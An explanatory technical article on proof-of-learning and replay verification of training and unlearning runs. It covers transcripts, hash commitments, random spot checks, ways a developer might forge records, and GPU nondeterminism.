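# Proof-of-learning and replay verification of training and unlearning runs

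## What does a training transcript contain, and what could it be asked to prove?

A training transcript is a record of how a developer produced a machine-learning model. It contains saved states of the model, the data used between them, and the code and settings, in enough detail for another party to replay parts of the computation, which means rerunning them and comparing the results with the recorded ones. Researchers first proposed such records in 2021, in a scheme called proof-of-learning, so that a model's owner could show that it had done the training. The records may also serve as evidence for regulators, including evidence of unlearning, which is the removal of data or knowledge from a trained model.

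Suppose a hospital gave patient letters to a developer without the patients' consent, and the developer trained a language model on them. A regulator orders the developer to remove the letters from the model. The developer later delivers a new model, a signed statement that the letters no longer affect it, and a transcript of the run that produced it. The letters are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The regulator, or an auditor acting for it, is the verifier. The verifier can check the transcript by computation, which it couldn't do with the statement alone, but it first needs to know what the transcript contains and which of the developer's claims the transcript could support.

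### Why a regulator might ask

One motive is the right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) established. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) connects that right to trained models through memorization. Models can retain parts of their training data, so deleting a file from the developer's disks may leave some of its content in the weights.

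US regulators have gone further and ordered the deletion of models. In January 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement requiring Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, to delete models and algorithms built from its users' photos and videos (EPIC, *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data*, 2021). The order covered models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users (Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). Under that wording, a model that had learned from the photos and then unlearned them would probably still count, because the company built it partly from them, while a model trained from scratch without the photos would not.

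Audit duties are the newest motive. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. Illinois followed California and New York in regulating large AI developers but went beyond both by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including fine-tuning. The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk and has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

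The Act's substantive sections mention neither replay nor the removal of training data. A transcript could still enter an audit indirectly. If a developer's published framework named unlearning as a safeguard, for example against knowledge useful for biological weapons, the auditor would have to ask whether the developer had carried it out, and the record of the run would be an obvious thing to request. Neither the GDPR nor the Everalbum order is known to require replay. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* mentions a compliance report after one year. Replay would add little to such an order, since no record of a training run can show that a company has destroyed every copy of a model.

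### How training produces weights

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. A loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. Moving every weight slightly against its gradient therefore lowers the loss.

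Computing the gradient over the whole dataset before every move would take too long. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a minibatch instead, a small group of training examples. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, the paper that introduced the scheme of that name, give the update rule in a form equivalent to this:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η · gₜ, where gₜ = (1/m) · Σ ∇L(example, Wₜ₋₁)

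Wₜ denotes all the weights after step t, and L denotes the loss. The sum runs over the m examples in the minibatch, so gₜ is their average gradient. The developer sets the learning rate η, a small number that controls how far the weights move at each step. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset.

The optimizer is the part of the program that applies this rule. Most optimizers in use keep information from one step to the next, called the optimizer state. SGD with momentum, for example, keeps a decaying sum of past gradients and updates the weights using that sum rather than the latest gradient alone.

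The training program uses random numbers to set the starting weights and to shuffle the data into minibatches. A generator computes these numbers from a starting value, called the seed, so a verifier with the same seed and code can reproduce them.

Developers routinely save checkpoints during long runs. A checkpoint holds the weights and whatever else the program needs to resume. The training between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment.

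### Fixing the record in advance

A transcript would be weak evidence if the developer could rewrite it after learning which segments the verifier would replay. Cryptographic hash functions prevent this. They turn a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change produces an unrelated one. For the functions now in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

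A developer commits to a file by handing over its hash. When the file is released later, anyone can hash it and compare the two hashes. If an outsider could guess the contents, as with a patient's name, the developer should add a long random string before hashing. Otherwise, the outsider could hash one guess after another until one matched.

Jia and colleagues require the record to include hashes of the training data whenever the developer withholds the data until the verifier asks for it. Without the hashes, a dishonest developer could submit invented checkpoints and later construct a dataset to fit them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, applies the same idea to the whole transcript. The developer first reports only hashes. Later it supplies the data, settings and checkpoints inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips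 that both parties trust, with no outside connection. The verifier can then check the record without seeing the raw contents.

A Merkle tree lets the developer commit to the whole record with one hash and later prove that a single entry belongs to it without producing the rest. Checking a single hash of the whole record would require the whole record. To build the tree, the developer hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. For four checkpoints with hashes c₀, c₁, c₂ and c₃, the root is H(H(c₀, c₁), H(c₂, c₃)), where H is the hash function. To show that the third checkpoint belongs to the committed record, the developer reveals that checkpoint together with c₃ and H(c₀, c₁). The verifier computes c₂ from the checkpoint, uses the other two hashes to recompute the root, and compares the result with the committed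 root. In a record of a million entries, proving that one entry belongs takes about 20 extra hashes.

A commitment fixes what the record contains but does not make it true, since a developer can commit to an invented checkpoint as easily as to a real one. Shavit suggests that developers commit to settings and minibatches before training starts, when they cannot yet know what weights the run will produce. He also notes that it is not obvious how to do this for online reinforcement learning, where the training data are generated during the run.

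### A transcript of three steps

Shavit defines a transcript as the settings needed to reproduce the run, the ordered minibatches and the checkpoints. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the same division and adds that the settings may include software and hardware details. An invented transcript for a model with a single weight illustrates the three parts.

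The model multiplies its input by the weight. The dataset has six examples, each written as (input, desired output). Examples 1 to 6 are, in order, (1, 3), (2, 2), (1, 1), (2, 4), (1, 2) and (1, 4). The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for one example is (weight × input − desired output) × input.

| Field for the whole run | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Model and loss | Code for the multiplication and for half the squared error |
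| Optimizer | SGD with momentum; each step keeps 0.5 of the old momentum |
| Minibatch size | 2 |
| Seed | 17, which gives the starting weight 0.5 and the order 4, 1, 6, 3, 2, 5 |
| Software and hardware | Versions of code and libraries; type and number of chips |
| Dataset | Merkle root over the six examples |

| Field for each step | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the minibatch | none | 4, 1 | 6, 3 | 2, 5 |
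| Hash of the minibatch | none | H(4, 1) | H(6, 3) | H(2, 5) |
| Learning rate | none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Checkpoint: weight | 0.5 | 0.925 | 1.295 | 1.45625 |
| Checkpoint: momentum | 0 | −4.25 | −3.7 | −1.6125 |
| Hash of the checkpoint | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |

To replay step 2, the verifier loads the checkpoint after step 1 and fetches examples 6 and 3. Their gradients at a weight of 0.925 are −3.075 and −0.075, which average −1.575. Half the old momentum is −2.125, and adding the average gradient gives a new momentum of −3.7. Subtracting the learning rate times the new momentum from the weight gives 0.925 + 0.37 = 1.295, which matches the recorded weight.

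If the developer had saved the weight but not the momentum, the verifier would have computed 1.0825 and rejected an honest record. Shavit likewise says that checkpoints for Adam, a widely used optimizer, must include the optimizer's state.

Real transcripts differ from this one in two ways that affect checking. Developers save a checkpoint only every so many steps, so the verifier has to replay a whole segment before it can compare anything. Arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs) can also vary slightly between runs, so the verifier usually accepts a small mismatch, called the tolerance, whereas the toy example allows an exact comparison.

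### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means retraining all or part of the model so that the forget set is not used to produce its weights. In the simplest version, the developer discards the old model, deletes the patient letters from the dataset and trains again from random weights. Thudi and colleagues point out that doing this for every request takes too much compute for large networks. Some methods split the data so that only part of the system needs retraining. The transcript of such a run looks like any other, except that the forget set should be missing from it. However, a developer could present the old model's weights as a fresh initialization and record hardly any training after that. Jia and colleagues therefore accept starting weights only if they pass a statistical test for having come from the stated random distribution or come with a valid transcript of their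 own.

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model, without retraining it, so that it behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Thudi and colleagues cite the example of amnesiac machine learning, in which the developer logs the weight changes that each piece of data caused during training and, on request, subtracts the relevant ones from the final weights. This takes far less computation than retraining. However, the resulting weights still come from a run that included the letters, and later updates in that run depended on earlier ones, as an honest transcript would show. Developers therefore have to support the result in other ways, such as comparing the weights with those of a retrained model or testing whether an outsider can tell that the letters were in the training data.

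### Three claims to keep apart

The developer in the hospital case may be using its transcript to claim that it computed the recorded steps, that it used only the recorded data, or that the model no longer contains the letters or their contents. Each claim needs different evidence, and the following sections examine how much of it a transcript can supply.

**These steps were computed.** Replay bears most directly on this claim, but a match shows only that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded outputs, not that the developer performed those steps at the time. Thudi and colleagues describe the result as plausibility. The verifier measures a single distance between two checkpoints and accepts anything below a threshold, so more than one checkpoint could pass. Jia and colleagues designed their scheme against an outsider who wants to claim someone else's model, does not know the random choices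 made in training, and hopes to spend less on computation than the real owner did. But a developer accused of keeping forbidden data knows everything about its own run and, as Shavit observes, may be willing to spend more than the original training cost to hide it.

**Only these data were used.** Inspecting a dataset cannot prove this, because a developer can show an auditor a clean dataset and train on a different one, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) notes. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public data trust, suggests using proof-of-learning to rule out the possibility that a developer trained on privately scraped data before training on the trust's data.

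The toy transcript shows why replay alone may not be enough to show which examples were used. Suppose example 6 belongs to the forget set, and the developer changes the entry for step 2 from "6, 3" to "1, 5" and updates the hash to match. At a weight of 0.925, the gradients of examples 1 and 5 are −2.075 and −1.075. Their average is still −1.575, so every later number in the record remains correct. The transcript no longer lists example 6, even though the model is unchanged.

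In this small case the seed would expose the alteration, because it puts examples 6 and 3 in the second minibatch. A developer who could choose the seed or the data order after training could hide the alteration more easily. This example uses convenient numbers, but Thudi and colleagues report finding such substitutions for standard models and datasets, with a small error at each step. Small omissions are a separate problem. Choi and colleagues concede that any check requiring much less computation than full retraining will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples. When a regulator acts on one patient's complaint, a few examples may be the entire forget set.

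**The data or knowledge is gone from the model.** Removing the data's influence from a model is different from removing the knowledge. If the retain set includes published case reports on the same patients, a model retrained without the letters may still reproduce the diagnoses. A model may also refuse every question about the patients while its weights still bear the effect of the letters. Thudi and colleagues conclude that weights alone cannot show unlearning, since the same weights can arise with or without the data in question. On their view, an auditor can check only that the developer correctly ran a procedure designed to remove the data. If that procedure does not remove what the regulator wanted removed, the influence of the letters, or the knowledge in them, may remain even when every entry in the transcript is accurate.

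## How does a verifier check a transcript by re-running parts of it?

A verifier can test whether the entries in a transcript are accurate by replaying them. Replaying the whole run would take about as much computation as the original training, so most schemes replay only some segments. The schemes differ mainly in how the verifier chooses those segments, which determines the kinds of cheating the verifier is likely to catch. In proof-of-learning, the verifier selects the segments in which the weights moved furthest, while in several later schemes it selects segments at random.

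### The original protocol

Jia and colleagues built proof-of-learning for two situations. In an ownership dispute, two parties claim to have trained the same model, perhaps because one stole it, and an arbitrator has to decide between them. In outsourced training, a model's owner has other people's machines compute parts of the run and wants to know whether the returned weights came from the work it requested. In both situations, the verifier needs to establish whether someone did the work, so the scheme counts a forged transcript as a successful attack only if making it took less computation than honest training. Its security argument therefore does not cover a developer that would use more computation than honest training to hide its use of the patient letters.

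The developer saves the weights at a fixed interval and logs the minibatch, its hash and the settings for every step. It then encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. This stops a thief from copying the record and claiming to have published it first.

The verifier works through four steps:

1. It checks that the starting weights look random, or that they come with a valid transcript of their own.
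2. It measures how far the weights moved in each segment and ranks the segments within each epoch by that distance.
3. It replays the top few segments of each epoch. For each one, it loads the recorded starting weights, checks the recorded minibatches against their hashes and computes the updates.
4. It measures the distance between the weights it obtained and the weights the developer recorded. If that distance exceeds the tolerance for any segment, it rejects the transcript.

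The first step uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether a set of numbers could plausibly have come from a given distribution. Common ways of initializing a network draw each layer's weights from a known normal or uniform distribution, so the verifier can compare each layer with the distribution the developer named. It rejects the transcript if any layer fits too poorly. In the experiments, one image classifier failed after seven training steps on average and a larger one after a single step, when both were still barely better than guessing. Because the test checks only how the values are distributed, it can expose a trained model presented as a fresh one but cannot prove that a random number generator produced the weights.

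When a run starts from an existing model, as approximate unlearning always does, the chain of transcripts has to reach back to a randomly initialized model. The chances of passing multiply along the chain, so if each honest transcript passed 99% of the time, a chain of ten would pass only about 90% of the time.

### Measuring the mismatch

The distance in the fourth step is the reproduction error. Jia and colleagues tried several ways of measuring it, including the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding weights) and the largest difference in any single weight. The raw distance depends on the model's size and architecture, so they divide it by a reference distance. To get the reference distance, they train two models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and data order, then measure how far apart the final weights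 are.

Normalized error = (largest reproduction error in the run) / (distance between two independently trained models)

A value near 1 means the replay ended about as far from the record as an unrelated model would be. The tolerance must be above the error that hardware noise causes in honest runs and well below the reference distance.

The main experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets each with 50,000 small training images. Each run lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. The results below from Jia and colleagues, measured in Euclidean distance, compare replaying single steps with replaying the whole run from its starting weights.

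| | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distance | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| Normalized error, single steps | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Normalized error, whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |

Replaying single steps gave almost the recorded weights, but replaying the whole run with the same starting weights, data order and settings gave a model nearly as far from the recorded one as an unrelated model. Small hardware differences at each step had accumulated. The verifier therefore starts each replay from a recorded checkpoint and compares the result soon afterwards. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a summary for general readers, puts the tolerance at about a hundredth of the reference distance. For these two models, that is five to ten times the error of an honest single step.

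### Why proof-of-learning checks the largest updates

Honest training tends to move the weights a little at a time. A forger who skips most of the training still has to get from random weights to the finished model, so some recorded step is likely to be suspiciously large.

Jia and colleagues tested this with a splice. The forger trains a stolen model for one more epoch, which produces a short, genuine record ending at a useful model. The forger also briefly trains a new model from random weights, which produces a genuine record with a valid start. After the forger joins the two records, every step replays correctly except the jump between them. In the experiments, this jump was about as large as the reference distance and much larger than any honest step. A verifier that replayed the largest step of each epoch, 200 steps in total, would catch it, but replaying 200 random steps would give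 only a 1 in 390 chance of doing so.

They also tried to build a record backwards from the final weights, by solving for earlier weights that would have led to them. Each backward step needs at least one gradient computation, so it takes at least as much computation as a training step, and in their tests it took many times more. After 50 backward steps on ResNet-20, the normalized error was 0.048, compared with 0.001 for single steps of honest training, and the weights they reached failed the test for random initialization. They conjecture, but do not prove, that working backwards with such methods always takes at least as much computation as training.

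They acknowledge a weakness in this rule. A forger who knows how many updates the verifier checks per epoch can make that many genuine but oversized updates as decoys, so that the false step ranks too low to be checked. One of the remedies they suggest is to check some random updates as well.

How much computation this check takes depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. If the developer saves at every step, replaying one step per epoch takes 1/390 of the original computation, but the record contains 78,000 checkpoints. Saving once per epoch is common and still keeps the normalized error well below 1. But each segment is then a whole epoch, so checking one segment per epoch repeats the entire run. With ten checkpoints per epoch, the record contains 2,000 checkpoints, and checking one segment per epoch repeats a tenth of the training.

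The verifier also needs the examples in every minibatch it replays. By the paper's formula, a verifier that replayed one step per epoch for 200 epochs would expect to see about 40% of the dataset. If the hospital's retain set contains other patients' records, the audit would expose many of them to the verifier.

### Random spot checks

A developer cannot plan around a selection that chance makes after the record is fixed. Suppose that a share s of the segments in a transcript was never computed, and that any such segment fails if the verifier replays it. One random draw lands on a genuine segment with probability 1 − s. The forged transcript passes only if all k draws do so:

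Probability of passing ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

The exact probability is slightly lower because the verifier does not draw the same segment twice. The table gives the bound for 10 and 29 draws.

| Share never computed | Passes 10 draws | Passes 29 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 75% |
| 10% | 35% | 5% |
| 30% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

If 10% of the segments are fabricated, a verifier needs 29 random draws to have at least a 95% chance of catching one, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. The same 29 draws are enough whether the run has 300 segments or 300,000, because the bound doesn't depend on the total number of segments. If a smaller share s is fabricated, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/s draws, or about 300 when s is 1%.

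In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested this bound as part of a system for verifying training in scientific projects. The developer, here a scientist, first publishes a blueprint that fixes the data, architecture and settings. At the end of each epoch, the developer hashes that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier trains a reference model under the same blueprint to judge whether the developer's reported gradient statistics look normal. It also replays ten random 50-step segments of the developer's run.

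For each segment, the verifier divides the distance between the replayed and recorded end weights by the distance the replay moved from the start. An error of 1 means the record is off by as much as the replay moved. This scale is stricter than the 2021 proof-of-learning scale. A segment may move the weights by only a small fraction of the reference distance used there, so an error that looks negligible on that scale could be as large as most of the segment's movement. To set the tolerance, the verifier replays segments of its own reference run and takes ten times the largest error, or a small minimum if that is larger.

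The main experiment covered 1,620 runs of three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In the dishonest runs, the developer reversed the sign of some gradient entries at every step, corrupted part of the training data, or stopped training early and invented the rest of the record. The last kind corresponds to the share s in the formula.

| | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network | Autoencoder |
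|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Accepted with 10% invented | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| Accepted with 30% invented | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Accepted with 50% invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data. Those attacks affected the whole run, so any segment the verifier drew would fail. The invented runs passed about as often as the formula predicts, except for the convolutional network at 10%, where 22 of 45 runs passed the spot check. In 21 of those runs, all ten draws missed the invented segments by chance. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which training had stopped. The developer had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and the error was 0.58, below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. The formula assumes that a false segment always fails when replayed, but a loose tolerance can let one pass.

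The statistical judge added little because it could not distinguish invented runs from honest ones. The developer had filled the gaps with slightly altered copies of its genuine statistics. The spot check alone did as well as the full system on two of the networks and slightly better on the third.

Verification took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as long as training the model again. Nearly all of that time went into the verifier's preparation, mainly its reference run. For the mid-sized perceptron, retraining took 25 seconds and verification took 52, of which replaying the ten segments took 0.4. A verifier with another way to set the tolerance could perhaps avoid most of this time. The experiments did not test larger models or forgers who design their records to survive replay.

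### Three conditions for the formula

The developer must not see the draws until it has committed to the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that reveals some of the draws after each epoch so that the developer can delete unneeded checkpoints, which cuts its storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the verifier has announced that it will check ten segments, and all ten have been drawn by epoch 15 of 25, the developer knows it can invent the last ten epochs without being caught. They suggest that the verifier decide separately whether to check each segment, with a fixed probability, so that past draws give no information about later ones.

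*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, avoids the problem by selecting the steps to check after the run is over. The developer first commits to the record of every step. The verifier then selects steps by combining the commitment with the next value from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. The prototype instead uses random numbers generated locally after the commitment. The developer must also be limited to one attempt. If a forged transcript has a 35% chance of passing and the developer can replace its commitment after an unlucky draw, three attempts raise the chance of passing to about 72%.

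Several verifiers can also share the work. In *SEDULity* (2025), a blockchain scheme that rewards people for training models, each member of a group draws its own segments to replay, and the transcript passes only if every check succeeds. A member that finds a bad segment tells the others, who replay it too.

Next, each segment must start from the state where the previous one ended. Otherwise, a developer could submit pieces of different runs, and each piece would replay correctly because the jumps would fall between segments, where no replay covers them. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee replays parts of a training run, prevents this by using a single ordered list of committed states, in which the end of one segment and the start of the next are the same entry. Any jump would then have to fall inside a segment, and a random draw could select that segment for replay.

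If a transcript lists the start and end states of each segment separately, the verifier can check that each segment starts where the previous one ended by comparing hashes, which takes almost no computation. These states should include the optimizer state as well as the weights. SciCheck records the optimizer state only at the start of a segment, so if the verifier matches only the weights, a developer could still change the momentum at a boundary and steer the next updates.

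Finally, the last segment must end at the model that the developer submits. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not yet require this, or require the segments to join. In the hospital case, a developer could use a small part of its effort for an honest run without the letters, submit that run's transcript, and keep using the old model. Every replay would succeed. To catch such a swap, the verifier in *Training Witnesses* (2026) recomputes the commitment from the submitted weights before replaying anything and confirms that it appears in the transcript. For unlearning, the commitment should be the last entry, because a transcript that also covers the original training includes checkpoints from before the removal, which still carry the influence of the letters.

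### A single altered segment

Checking randomly drawn segments works well against a developer that skipped a large part of the training, but badly against one that changed a single segment. A verifier that draws k of n segments has a k/n chance of including any particular one. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, ten draws would have caught one altered segment between 1.5% and 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run. Xia and colleagues calculate that checking 10 steps out of 200 has a 5% chance of catching at least one bad step if the run contains one, 23% if it contains five and 41% if it contains ten.

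Replaying later segments will not expose an altered checkpoint, because the developer can train honestly from it and every later segment will replay correctly. Suppose the developer in the hospital case retrains the model in 200 segments. It uses only the retain set in 199 of them, but in one it trains on the letters while recording other minibatches. The final model has learned from the letters, but a check of ten random segments will miss this 95% of the time.

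An unlearning phase at the end of a long run raises the same difficulty. If the phase takes up two of 200 segments and the developer invented both, a random sample of ten segments will miss them about 90% of the time. But the verifier knows where the unlearning is supposed to have happened, so it can replay those two segments in full and sample the rest at random.

A verifier that does not know which steps to check could use the developer's own measurements to choose them. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how unusual the reported change in loss and the size of the weight update are. They draw most of the steps to check from the top 15% of the ranking and the rest from all remaining steps, which combines the idea behind proof-of-learning's selection rule with random checks. They tested the ranking by fine-tuning a language model of about seven billion weights with LoRA, which trains a small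 set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each run had 200 steps, five of which they altered.

When the alteration was a learning rate four times too high, the top 15% contained three of the five altered steps in each of three runs. The verifier then needed 19 draws for a 90% chance of selecting at least one altered step, compared with 74 if it drew evenly from the whole run. When the alteration was a skipped update, the top 15% contained one of the 15 altered steps across the three runs. The verifier then needed 33 draws in one run and 92 in the other two, which is more than the 74 needed when drawing evenly. Of the two alterations, a skipped update more closely resembles an unlearning step that the developer never performed. The developer also supplies the measurements and could smooth them to keep a false step out of the top group.

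More draws also take more time, partly because the verifier has to replay every step from the preceding checkpoint to the selected step. In a separate 100-step test with checkpoints every five steps, Xia and colleagues planted three false entries and drew ten steps to check. The verifier found a false entry at the eighth step it checked and stopped. By then it had replayed 34 steps, and the audit had taken about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered segment at an unknown position, a verifier that draws segments with equal probability would have to replay 95% of them.

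## Why do repeated training steps give different weights, and can they be made identical?

A verifier needs a tolerance because a GPU can run the same step twice, from the same checkpoint with the same minibatch, and end at slightly different weights. Computers round after nearly every operation on the numbers used in training, so the order in which a GPU adds numbers affects the sum. Developers can remove these differences, but doing so adds anywhere from a few percent to several times the original training time. If honest replays always give the same bits, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes. A regulator with one ordinary computer could then settle a dispute about a training run, even if the regulator could never repeat the run.

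### A sum that depends on its order

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. FP16, a 16-bit format, keeps 11 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but only every 32nd one near its largest value, 65,504. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

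a + (b + c) = 65,504 + (−65,504) = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503. FP16 cannot represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. Each addition follows IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Changing the order of additions usually affects only the last digits of a result, but the effect is larger here because two very large numbers cancel.

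Training consists largely of long sums. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many products, often thousands, and the gradient for a minibatch is a sum over its examples.

### What changes the order

A GPU carries out each operation by running a small program called a kernel, which divides the work among thousands of threads. To compute a sum, groups of threads each add up a part, and the kernel combines the parts. Some kernels use atomic additions, in which each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as that part is ready. The order of the additions then depends on the order in which the threads finish, which can vary between two runs on the same chip. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) names variable delays in memory access as one cause.

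The kernel may also differ from run to run. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that training software chooses among several kernels for the same operation according to the size of the matrices, the hardware and sometimes a quick speed test. A new library version may contain different kernels or choose differently. A different GPU model has a different number of processing units, so the same kernel may divide a sum differently.

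Chips can give different results even when they perform operations in the same order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that one chip may compute a × b + c with a single rounding and another with two. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different chips. Srivastava and colleagues found that five NVIDIA GPUs drew the same random numbers for requests of up to 40,960 values, but at 40,961 an older GPU differed from the rest.

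Large runs add communication between GPUs. In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes part of the minibatch, and the GPUs then sum their gradients. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across GPUs, and context parallelism splits long texts. Changing the number of GPUs changes how the work is split, which changes the sums. The communication library also sets the order in which the GPUs combine their parts, based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout.

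Two chips can return different results for a single operation. Badash and colleagues multiplied the FP16 lists (65,504, 1, −65,504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) entry by entry and added the four products. The correct answer is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.0020, but an NVIDIA L40S returned 0. The cause is unclear. In their later tests, the matrix units of the two chip generations used the same structure for addition, so the software that passed the numbers to those units may have been responsible.

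### How small differences grow

A rounding difference in one step gives the next step slightly different weights to start from, which changes its gradient too. Suppose that two machines replay the same run, and dₜ is the gap between their values for one weight after step t. For plain SGD and a small gap,

dₜ ≈ (1 − η · h) · dₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where η is the learning rate and eₜ is the new rounding difference. The curvature h measures how fast the gradient rises as the weight increases. Where the loss curves gently upwards, h is positive and old differences fade. Where it curves downwards, h is negative and they grow. A growth of only 0.1% per step would multiply an early gap by about 22,000 over 10,000 steps. In a real network the weights also affect one another. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) traces the extreme sensitivity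 of training to the combination of repeated steps and nonlinear functions in the network.

When Jia and colleagues replayed whole training runs, the final weights were nearly as far from the recorded ones as those of an unrelated model. Srivastava and colleagues found a much smaller gap. Averaged over ten pairs of models, the Euclidean distance between the final weights was 1.1 when only the GPU type differed and 133.2 when the order of the data differed. Srivastava and colleagues used the same software version and deterministic library settings when comparing GPU types, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups' results.

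The number format also affects how much results change with the number of GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with eight billion weights, in BF16, a common 16-bit training format, and in MXFP4, which stores each number in about four bits. Switching from two GPUs to four changed 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens (words or pieces of words) in MXFP4 as in BF16. Repeating a run on two GPUs gave identical bits in either format. A verifier that replayed 4-bit training on a different number of GPUs would therefore probably need a looser tolerance than for 16-bit training.

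The same noise can also affect test results for a finished model. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a model with seven billion weights, where changing the batch size, GPU count and GPU generation shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. An auditor who queries the hospital model about its patients could get different answers on different machines.

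### Deterministic settings on one type of GPU

If both sides use the same hardware, the simplest remedy is to train in a deterministic mode. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has one that restricts it to operations that give the same result every time. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but three types gave three different models, even with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, getting the same result again on the same machine, from bitwise reproducibility across different hardware.

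Published figures for the overhead of determinism vary widely. Rhyner and colleagues list 2% for Megatron Core, a library for training large models, while *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. One slow part is computing gradients for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the tokens in a text to each other. *DASH* describes a way to schedule this computation that makes it up to 1.28 times as fast. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its model, describes deterministic kernels for the entire training and inference process, which the company says have "minimal performance overhead".

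Reinforcement learning is harder to reproduce because the model's own outputs become its training data. The inference software that produces these outputs groups requests into batches of varying size, and a change in batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote kernels whose results do not depend on batch size, which reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, lowered that reduction to about 34% and, with another project, extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. In principle, a verifier could then regenerate the training data from the recorded seeds, so the developer would not have to commit to that data before the run.

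Matching the hardware may be the main obstacle in an audit. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), repeated inference gave identical bits only under fixed conditions, including the GPU model, the software stack, the number format and how the work was split between GPUs. A verifier without the same chips could borrow some from the developer, but would then have to trust machines owned by the party it is checking.

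### Recording how each number was rounded

Srivastava and colleagues devised a method for a developer and a verifier with different GPUs. The developer computes in 64-bit precision (FP64) and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits (FP32). Differences in the order of addition affect only the last digits of the 64-bit values, so rounding removes nearly all of these differences. The method fails when the developer's value and the verifier's value lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

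For example, if values are rounded to whole numbers and the developer's GPU produces 2.4999 while the verifier's produces 2.5001, the developer gets 2 and the verifier gets 3. To prevent this, the developer writes "down" in a log, and the verifier follows the log and also rounds to 2. But following the log everywhere would create new errors. If the developer has 2.0001 and the verifier has 1.9999, both round to 2 without the log, but a verifier that followed a "down" entry would get 1. The developer therefore writes "ignore" when a value is already close to its rounded result.

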